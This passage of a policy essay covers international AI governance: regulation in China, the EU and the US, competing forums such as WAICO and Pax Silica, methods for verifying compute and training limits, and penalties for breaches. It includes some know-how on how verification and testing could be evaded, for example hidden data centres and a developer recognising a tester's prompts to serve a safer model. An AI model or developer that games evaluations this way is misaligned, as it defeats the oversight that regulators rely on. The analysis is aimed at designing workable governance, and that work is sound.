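Suppose a Chinese company trains an open-weight model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and offers it in China, the EU and the United States. An employer in each place uses it to rank job applicants.

In China, a company must file with the Cyberspace Administration before it opens a chatbot to the public. The company tests the model itself and submits the results. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes the Chinese approach as centralised monitoring combined with algorithm filing and security assessments that the state can audit.

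In 2024 China's standards committee TC260 told companies to test their models on at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and make sure that at least 90% of the answers were acceptable. A model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. Companies and governments elsewhere have struggled to agree on measurable limits like these. China could set them because one authority decides what counts as acceptable. But most of the risks on the committee's list concern content, so the tests reveal little about whether a model could help a hacker.

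Chinese national standards are either mandatory, like the one for labelling AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025, or recommended. A recommended standard can have much the same force as a mandatory one if the regulator relies on it when deciding whether to approve a product. The filing rule might not apply to the employer's ranking tool, because the rule covers services offered to the public.

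In the EU, the model and the ranking tool fall under different parts of the AI Act. The model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the law presumes it poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, even though the weights are public. A 2025 code of practice explains how to do this but lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

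The ranking tool counts as high-risk because it affects people's access to work. Its provider has to meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The Act states these in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which work as follows:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts it.
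2. National standards bodies comment on the draft and approve it.
3. The Commission checks that it fits the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A company that follows the listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity". Regulators presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and one that disagrees has to show why.

A company can ignore the standard, but it must then find its own way to prove that it complies with the law. Most would rather follow the standard and be presumed to comply, so doing so becomes the usual way to obey the law, even though it is voluntary.

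The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the drafters missed the deadline. They had started before legislators finished the Act, had to reach consensus among many countries and companies, and had few precedents for turning fundamental rights into technical requirements. JTC 21's first standard was approved only in 2026, and some participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise counted the approval as one of the summer's successes.

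By then the EU had delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months, through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. For recruitment tools, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act's transparency rules still took effect on August 2, and the delay didn't cover the duties on frontier models.

The delay is defensible, because companies would otherwise have had to guess what the law required. But it also gives companies that dislike a law a reason to drag out the drafting of its standards, which they can do because their engineers sit on the committees. A frontier safety law that relied on standards in this way could stall for the same reason.

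In the United States, no binding federal standard applies to the model. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* found in October 2025 that no federal law or regulation covered large language models or agents. The government has since created a voluntary review, but it excludes open-weight models. California's SB 53 doesn't apply either, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In New York City, however, employers can't use the ranking tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers there therefore face a stricter testing rule for sorting job applications than the developer faces for the model's hacking ability.

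The company could satisfy all three systems without any two of them measuring the same thing. European officials assess systemic risk and Chinese officials assess political content, so neither could use the company's filing with the other.

### What ISO and IEC have agreed

The international AI committee, SC 42, is one of the few places where American, Chinese and European experts write AI standards together. An American body, ANSI, runs its secretariat. The committee has agreed on a common vocabulary for AI and guidance for managing its risks. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI.

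Like ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 covers a management process. The company sets its own objectives and decides which risks to accept. The standard doesn't list dangerous capabilities or define a pass mark for models.

China adopted the text as a recommended national standard in 2024, so American and Chinese developers can already hold equivalent certificates. Although this was an easy agreement for the two rivals to reach, it could help their engineers understand each other's records.

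The EU's drafters couldn't simply copy ISO/IEC 42001 into European law because it mainly helps an organisation meet its own aims, whereas the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of people outside the organisation. JTC 21 therefore had to write a separate standard on quality management. SC 42 also leaves it to national law to set which uses of AI are banned, how much risk is acceptable, who can stop a release and what the penalty is.

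### The forums compared

Governments discuss these remaining questions in forums with very different members and powers. The table gives the latest membership figures:

| Forum | Members | Main task | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members; 163 countries sent delegations | Discussion | None |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Reviewing evidence | None |
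| WAICO | 38 founding members (November 2026) | AI access and training for developing countries | A treaty, but with no limits on models |
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories (August 2026) | Securing AI supply chains | None |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven countries and the EU | Voluntary reporting by developers | None |
| Council of Europe convention | At least 17 signatories, counting the EU as one | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binds states that ratify it |
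| NAAIMES | Nine countries and the EU | Test methods | None |

The UN forums have the widest membership but the least power. More than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, attended the Global Dialogue's first session in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel has three years. The panel's co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. That should help governments that distrust each other use the panel's findings, but others will have to turn those findings into rules.

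The UN's preparations also revealed a disagreement about what AI governance is for. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. For a country with few computers and no frontier developer, access to AI may well be a more urgent problem than safety.

China's new organisation, WAICO, appeals to such countries. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, and eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a November report from the Chinese state news agency, put the number at 38 and said that China had been the first to ratify the agreement. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. None of the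 first 37 belongs to the G7.

WAICO's stated priorities are capacity-building, matching suppliers of AI with buyers, and supporting the UN, but it could still affect technical standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. SESEC, which monitors Chinese standards policy for Europe, leaves open whether members will develop standards together or in practice adopt China's.

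WAICO's voting rules give China no formal veto. According to the law professor Magliveras (2026), the Council needs two-thirds of its members present and tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting. If all 38 founding members ratify, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of those could carry a vote. China will probably have more influence than its one vote gives it, because it is the founder and host and the only member with companies near the frontier.

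Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise dismissed WAICO as mostly "an optics exercise", with no Western and few African members. The complaint about African membership is weak, since 13 of the 37 members in SESEC's list are African. The criticism that members have made few clear commitments is more persuasive. Caixin Global reports that China has offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which is useful but has little to do with limiting dangerous models.

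The American alternative, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 as a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. It grew from seven signatories to 24 after a summit in June 2026 and 25 by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The EU is one of them. At the June summit, 35 countries, including the United States, signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement makes Pax Silica an unlikely place to propose limits on frontier models, though it doesn't stop signatories from imposing their own.

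In November, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. The signatories include the United States, Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Any good safety standard should protect models from theft, but a group led by Washington probably has China in mind as a possible thief, so the declaration would be hard to extend to China.

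In 2023, the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for advanced AI developers through the Hiroshima AI Process. It also has a framework for companies to report what they do, which officials updated in May 2026. The G7 leaders met in France the following month and invited the heads of several AI companies, but the leaders' final texts didn't mention the Hiroshima process.

Only the Council of Europe's convention creates binding duties about how states use AI. After about two years of negotiation, it opened for signature in September 2024 (GPPi, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, 2026). Its signatories include the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States, but it binds only those that ratify it.

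The negotiators reached agreement by narrowing the text. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and leaves each state to decide how to deal with other private uses, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. It also exempts national security. The one binding treaty among these forums could therefore largely exclude a company's decision to release a frontier model, and would completely exclude a secret military model.

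NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has the most relevant expertise but no Chinese member. China has started building testing partnerships elsewhere. At a UN technology summit in July 2026, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. If the two groups don't compare methods, they could develop incompatible tests before any government proposes a shared limit.

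### How governments choose a forum

Jupille, Mattli and Snidal argue that governments have limited time and information, so they tend to stay with an institution that works well enough instead of searching every possible forum for the best one. They tend to create a new institution only when the existing ones serve them badly.

This fits China's behaviour quite well. It takes part in SC 42, where it has a vote like any other national member, but it has no seat in the G7 or NAAIMES. In WAICO, it can shape the agenda from the start. The United States has seats in all the older groups but can't keep China out of the UN or ISO. Through Pax Silica, it can choose its partners and discuss supply chains without also negotiating over regulation.

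States can therefore weaken a safety standard before anyone votes on it by choosing where to discuss it. A state that opposes limits doesn't have to defend its opposition in a forum devoted to supply chains or training. It can also support a broad safety statement at the UN, which has no power to enforce it, and keep its own models out of any forum that might enforce it.

Smaller states can take advantage of the competition. Tran calls countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states" because they have technical ability and room to choose between the great powers. They can wait to see which technology prevails before choosing a side, or align with a power on some issues but not others. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 while repairing relations with Washington after a turbulent year, as Bloomberg Law's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain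 Security* (2026) reports. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, and has offered to host a WAICO regional office.

Tran also thinks such states could act as brokers. Even developers don't fully understand how their models work, so outsiders have to rely on audits and certificates, which gives power to whoever issues them. Washington and Beijing wouldn't trust each other's certificates, but both might trust one from Singapore.

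Using middle powers as brokers is promising, but a broker needs skilled testers, access to models and good relations with both sides. Kenya belongs to both NAAIMES and WAICO, so it could share testing methods between them, but it has far less testing capacity than Britain or the United States. Middle powers also depend on the countries they would be judging. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance about access to American frontier models after the US government restricted Fable 5. A country that fears losing access may hesitate to fail an American model.

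### Does the split do harm?

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and companies often don't know which to follow or which auditors to hire. Large developers can pay lawyers to work this out, but small ones may stay out of a market. The report also warns that multinational firms may choose whichever rules are most convenient.

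The effect on safety is harder to judge, because duplicate tests can catch more dangerous models. Suppose three countries each require a model to pass a test before release there, and each test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time. If the tests miss models for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss a dangerous one is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single shared test. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because similar tests tend to miss the same things and a developer whose model failed in one country could still release it in the others.

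One possible middle way is mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the others' test results. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for mutually recognised standards for testing models. Developers would have to pass only once, which would save time and reduce the demand for scarce testers. But they would also have an incentive to use the weakest laboratory. If one laboratory detected only 50% of dangerous models, every country that accepted its results would be exposed to the ones it missed. A mutual recognition agreement would therefore need a minimum standard for testers and some way to expel those who fell below it.

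Overlapping forums also have political advantages. When the G7's leaders left out the Hiroshima process, NAAIMES could carry on with its joint tests. Small groups can move faster than the UN, and membership can be matched to the task, since a scientific panel benefits from broad membership but a group that shares details of dangerous capabilities should be small. One participant in the discussion described by Tanner and colleagues compared the UN to an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions without creating new ones.

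This defence works best when the forums do different jobs and share their results. WAICO and Pax Silica have different jobs, and neither has so far imposed rules on frontier developers, so they have no rules that conflict. Merging them wouldn't produce a safety limit. The stronger objection is that they encourage governments to think in terms of two camps, a risk that several of the same participants raised, and that they take up officials' time. Small countries with only a few AI experts can't send them to every meeting.

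A split would do more damage in standards for AI agents, where some participants thought the United States and China might diverge. Agents built by different companies need common ways to identify themselves, pass on instructions and prove that someone has authorised them. If American and Chinese agents used incompatible systems, it would be harder for investigators to trace an agent that caused harm across the border. This is close to the pure coordination problem that Krasner described, so both countries could gain from a common system even if they never agreed on a limit. Agreement will get harder once each country has built an industry around its own system.

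## What can be checked across borders, and why checking threatens secrets

If the United States and China adopted the same test for dangerous cyber capabilities, each would still want evidence that the other's developers were running it and holding back the models that failed. Either could ask to send inspectors, but an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also see something worth stealing or attacking.

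### Too little openness or too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Fear of cheating can't explain it alone, because a state could dispel that fear by letting its rival look around. In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it, and an agreement has to meet two requirements:

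- **Transparency:** the monitoring state must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating doesn't pay.
- **Security:** what the monitoring state learns mustn't give it such an advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the agreement.

Sometimes no level of openness is both enough to deter cheating and safe for the state being inspected. Suppose a state would gain 60 by cheating undetected and lose 40 if its rival caught it. Cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is at least 60%. Suppose also that satellites and spies would detect cheating 30% of the time, that inspecting commercial data centres would raise this to 50%, and that inspecting military ones as well would raise it to 80%. If the military inspections would also show the rival how to disable those sites, the state will refuse them. The inspections it can safely allow give only a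 50% chance of detection, and its rival needs 60%, so they make no agreement, though both would have preferred one.

If monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two states in the model could always reach an agreement, however tempting cheating was. They could monitor each other closely enough that a cheat would get no head start. The obstacle is therefore the other information that monitoring reveals.

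The obstacle is more serious when the monitoring state has to look closely and when the other state keeps unrelated secrets in the places to be inspected. The monitoring state has to look more closely if the banned item is small, quick to make or similar to something civilian. Saddam Hussein's palaces, for example, were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would also have revealed how he was protected.

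### What an inspector could learn from a data centre

A frontier data centre is hard to hide. But its operator can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, train a banned model or analyse intelligence, so a verifier who locates the data centre must still determine how the chips are being used.

A developer's most valuable secret there is its model weights, the parameters that training produces. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training methods are even easier to steal, because an engineer could remember the main ideas.

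Military data centres are the hardest case. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a monitor could learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. An adversary could use a list of those sites to choose targets. This risk needn't rule out an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

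An agreement could leave military sites out, as the nuclear deal with Iran did, but a government could then train a banned model at one of those sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can enter a data centre without seeing the military site. That would make commercial data centres easier to inspect, but not the chips that the army itself uses.

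### Finding the chips

A verifier could draw on five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | Secrets at risk | Does it work now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and location | Who has chips, and where | What the chips are doing | Military stockpiles and possible targets | Partly; new chips are easier to track than old ones |
| Satellite images and power use | Large data centres | Small or disguised ones | Industrial capacity | Yes, above about 10 megawatts |
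| Records of computation | Whether training stayed within a limit | Training on hidden chips | Training methods and the pace of research | Not against a state determined to cheat |
| Test results | What a submitted model can do | Other models the developer has | Weights and test questions | Only in a pilot between partners |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Potentially any breach | Projects with few, loyal staff | Anything the staff know | Yes, but nobody knows how reliably |

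Chips are a good place to start because so few companies can make them. A few firms dominate chip design, manufacturing and lithography, and only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record every new chip, then check random samples to see whether the chips are where their owners say. Chinese factories would have to admit inspectors too.

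Older chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, including any that smugglers have diverted. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the data centres that house only 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for large data centres.

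Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and may have a row of cooling towers beside a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In a study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones.

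Electricity records don't fill this gap, because a steady 10-megawatt load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a chemical plant. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a state had deliberately hidden. Intelligence agencies may do better, since the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study using public information.

### Checking what the chips did

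When a developer declares its large training runs and other major uses of its chips, Baker and colleagues say a verifier must check four things: that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will choose the check it is most likely to beat, so if three of them would catch a violation 95% of the time and the fourth 40%, the whole system would catch about 40% of violations.

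Security features built into AI chips could sign a record of every program they run. This method would reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security feature. Engineers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust that the security features in American-designed chips recorded its work accurately and did nothing else.

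Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed one that sits on a data centre's connection to the outside world. It would work like this:

1. The device computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the data passing in or out. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash alone.
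2. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The developer must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against what the developer declared.

The verifier doesn't need to check everything. If a fraction p of the records are false, the chance of finding at least one false record in k random checks is

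1 − (1 − p)^k

so 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching a developer that falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there were.

The design also deals with the risk of spying. A passive splitter on the cable gives the developer a copy of the signal sent to the verifier, so the developer can confirm that only hashes are leaving. But the device is only a specification so far. It is meant to stop a developer from secretly getting the results of a banned run out of the data centre, but it can't directly prevent the run. It also needs inspectors or cameras to make sure there is no second cable.

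Power meters could show whether chips had used more electricity than the declared work required, but a small training run could go undetected within the margin of error. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where the devices move around and armies guard the details.

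### Testing models and asking staff

A verifier can test a rival's model without receiving its weights by using confidential computing, a security feature in some chips. The developer encrypts its weights and the verifier encrypts its questions, so only a program they have both approved can read them. The program runs the test and reports a pass or a fail. This would let American testers keep their questions secret while a Chinese developer kept its weights secret. The same would work with the countries swapped.

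Britain's AISI has tried confidential evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. All three had reason to want it to work, so the pilot is weak evidence that the method would survive an attack by a hostile state. A pass also covers only the model tested, so the verifier still has to check which model the developer is using.

Employees may know about violations that no device detects. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, excluding Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini credits 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%, and a government could lower it further by threatening informants. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people involved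 in AI development, which would make whistleblowing less reliable.

Interviews are also risky, because an employee who talks to foreign inspectors can give away training methods. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions. But methods like these need little new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that they will be critical if states need verification soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable today, though it takes too much labour for continuous monitoring.

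### Why training is easier to check than use

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few, as Barnett points out. Verifiers can therefore concentrate on large data centres when checking a limit on training, but they might have to look almost anywhere to check a limit on use.

Outsiders can only partly check compliance with the rule that developers test models for cyber capabilities and withhold those above a limit. They can see whether a company is selling a model, but they can't easily see whether its engineers are using it themselves or whether an intelligence agency has a copy. To rule this out, a verifier would have to know where every copy of the weights was and how each was being used. The most promising approach, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is to keep the weights in a few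 monitored places, with security that even the developer's own staff can't defeat.

Rules about behaviour are hard to check for a similar reason. A dishonest company could recognise a tester's prompts or internet address and answer with a safer model. Rules about security are hard to check without exposing secrets, because a developer that shows a foreign inspector how it protects its weights also shows a potential thief what to get past.

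A limit on the computation used in training is the easiest to check but not the most important, because the amount of computation indicates how much work went into a model, not what the model can do or how safely it behaves. Daley accepts this and proposes a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and monitor them, without necessarily capping them. Each side would get warning of what the other was building, but a state that thought a small lead would bring lasting dominance wouldn't want to give its rival that warning.

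### How a compute threshold decays

A compute threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations, gets weaker as algorithms improve. If developers need r times less computation each year to reach the same capability, then

computation needed after t years = computation needed today / r^t

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to train a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. After three years, it would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations at the lowest estimate and about 4.6 × 10²⁰ at the highest.

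To see what this means for a verifier, assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is realistic for an H100 in training, and ignore limits on memory:

| Chips | Training time today | After three years, r = 3 | After three years, r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 11 days | 2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 107 days | 19 minutes |
| 1 | 7,900 years | 290 years | 13 days |

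At the slow rate, the training run could move within three years from a data centre that inspectors can find by satellite to one they would probably miss. At the fast rate, a single chip could complete the run in two weeks, and inspectors would have no way to look for it.

If governments left the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, developers could build the dangerous model legally. Even at the slow rate, a run just below the threshold in three years would be as effective as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations today. If governments lowered the threshold to keep up, they would have to check many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail before the monitoring of known ones.

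Three years of progress at the fast rate is an extreme case, but the slow rate isn't a safe assumption either. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could rapidly improve algorithms. Developers can also weaken a threshold further by letting a trained model compute for longer when it answers, which makes it more capable, or by spreading one training run across many small data centres.

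Barnett thinks governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would also have to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors could interview the fairly small number of researchers who can advance frontier AI, and might notice if many disappeared into a secret programme. Detecting restricted research would become much harder once AI systems could do it themselves.

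Baker and colleagues doubt that states can prevent any given capability indefinitely. They see monitoring as a way to learn of new capabilities early and prepare defences before everyone has those capabilities. This is less demanding for governments than prevention and seems more realistic, provided they use the time. For a cyber capability, this could mean fixing the flaws that a new model finds before weaker developers can train a similar model.

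### Why nobody can recall a model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may download them. A government can fine the developer or order it to remove the files, but this doesn't affect the copies. If the model runs on a few chips, enforcing a ban on its use would require monitoring very small computers all over the world. A rule for open-weight models therefore has to take effect before publication, but a single developer in a country outside the agreement could still supply everyone else.

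Open weights make one part of verification easier because testers in any country can examine the same model, which avoids much of the conflict between transparency and security. But these tests happen after release, too late to keep a dangerous model out of circulation, and users may have altered their copies.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can stop using the model, but it can't prove that it has deleted it. Developers train frontier models on many chips at once and save versions along the way, so many copies exist before training ends. An inspector can watch someone erase a drive without knowing whether there is another copy. Tamper-proof logs wouldn't prove deletion either, because an insider might extract the weights from the hardware in other ways. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem".

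This is why Barnett wants governments to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models rather than plan to contain them afterwards. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and builds on a treaty proposal that would halt training above a threshold. That plan would let existing models keep running, on the assumption that they aren't catastrophically dangerous. But Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help build a directly harmful one. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, so their models may soon meet that definition. An agreement would then have to cover the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

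### The case for optimism

Optimists think verification can work even if every method is imperfect. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers: features in chips, network devices, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. The actual chance would be lower because the same precaution can defeat several layers. A small, loyal team, for example, is less likely to produce either a whistleblower or a revealing interview.

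National intelligence agencies can monitor a state without its cooperation. The United States and China will spy on each other's AI projects with or without an agreement, and other countries could rely on each to expose the other's violations. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it knows about a violation, and other governments may then not believe the accusation.

The optimists also focus on hardware because it is physical. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an argument that verification could become about as manageable for AI as it was for nuclear weapons if states focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. Tamper-evident hardware, which shows when someone has interfered with it, is a more modest goal than tamper-proof hardware, but it works only if inspectors return to check it. Harack and colleagues reach their fairly hopeful conclusion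 even though they assume that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can train large models across several small data centres.

As a crude fallback, a state could switch off its declared chips and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. This needs little new technology, and it largely avoids the trade-off between checking and secrecy, because a chip that isn't running reveals very little about weights or training methods. But the state would lose everything the chips would have earned, and the inspections still wouldn't reveal hidden chips.

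So far, researchers have shown that they can find large data centres, trace most chips to their owners and run a confidential test between willing partners. There is also a limited, open-source version of the signed records that chips could produce. None of this shows that the methods would work against a state with a large budget and a strong reason to cheat. Daley regards it as conjecture that a verifier could check such a state's compliance without learning its other secrets.

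Daley also warns that better analysis could make agreement harder. Even a record of when chips were busy could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments if a rival combined it with satellite images and hiring data. A state that feared this would share less information, and its rival, now less certain, would demand more. Although engineers can reduce the uncertainty, politicians decide how much of it to accept. In 1963, Moscow offered three nuclear inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and neither number came from a scientific calculation.

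Some of the technical doubts would be cheap to investigate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of their device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. American and Chinese engineers could each start trying to smuggle data past it without a treaty.

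## How breaches could be punished without a world regulator

If inspectors caught a state breaking an AI agreement, other governments would have to punish it themselves, for example by restricting access to their markets or technology or, as a last resort, by using military force.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters cheating if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

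In the two-state example with e, how much a state minds losing, set at 0.8, a state gets 0.570 if both comply and 0.678 if it alone cuts safety, so cheating gains it 0.108. If its rival has a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty must be more than about 0.22 to deter cheating. At 20% the penalty must be more than 0.54, which is nearly everything the state would get by complying. At 10% it must be more than 1.08, which exceeds the value of a safe victory, 1.

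The formula assumes that a rival always punishes the cheating it detects. If the cheat expects only a 50% chance of being punished if caught, the penalty has to double. Great powers often have reason to doubt such threats, because a penalty large enough to hurt them usually also hurts the state that imposes it. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%. China responded with tariffs of 125% and limits on exports of rare earths, which American factories need. About a month later the two governments agreed to suspend most of the tariffs.

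The penalty also has to take effect in time. Tariffs that do their damage over several years won't deter a government that expects to win the AI race within a year.

### Access to a large market

Companies are easier to punish than states, and a government can fine any company that does business in its market. Companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to make separate products. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. The law firm Steptoe thinks the size of the EU market, with 450 million consumers, pushes big technology companies to adopt EU rules worldwide.

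Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. If skipping a test earned that developer €300 million, the maximum fine would deter it as long as the chance of detection was above 25%.

A developer can avoid an EU fine by keeping its models off the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU the versions of its Llama 3.2 models that can process images. Control over market access also gives the EU little power over models that a company uses only in its home country, and none over another country's military models. The European Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no assets in Europe.

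The main obstacle to punishing American developers is retaliation. The White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025) made it US policy to impose tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations that the administration considers discriminatory or disproportionate. It also directed officials to consider any foreign measure that "could require a United States company to jeopardize its intellectual property". Inspecting how a developer trains its models might well be such a measure.

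The pressure on Brussels has continued since:

- In November 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered to lower steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU softened its digital rules, as Corlin (2025), in *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*, reported. The tariffs stood at 50%. Teresa Ribera, the EU's antitrust chief, replied that the rules were "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025).
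- In December, Fortune (2025) reported that the US Trade Representative was threatening to retaliate over the Digital Markets Act, which covers competition, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online safety.
- On July 23, 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs on countries whose practices the US finds unreasonable or discriminatory. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF", according to Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*.
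- In October, the administration repeated its condition for lowering the steel tariffs, according to a POLITICO report that Penfrat (2026) posted.

This pressure has mostly concerned competition and online content, not frontier safety. The tariffs that Washington proposed in November 2026 on 14 trading partners, including the EU, are separate, because the USTR (2026) based them on excess manufacturing capacity. But the AI Act could be the next target, since ICLE, an American research centre, has asked the USTR to treat it as a trade barrier.

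The American case is that European rules single out American companies. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) sets out what an investigation could cover if talks with Brussels fail. But retaliatory tariffs usually fall on businesses outside the dispute. 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, quotes a trade consultant, Yan Guangpu, who expects the main victims to be European exporters with little connection to technology. If the EU fined an American AI developer, the United States might respond with tariffs on European steel, which would give steelmakers good reason to lobby against the next fine.

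Even so, the threats haven't stopped the Commission from enforcing its rules. It fined Google eight months after Lutnick's offer. Smaller economies may be less able to resist. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that the US government's 2026 report on trade barriers lists 34 jurisdictions, including Kenya and Vietnam, for their laws on cross-border data, up from 27 a year earlier.

### Bans on trade with outsiders

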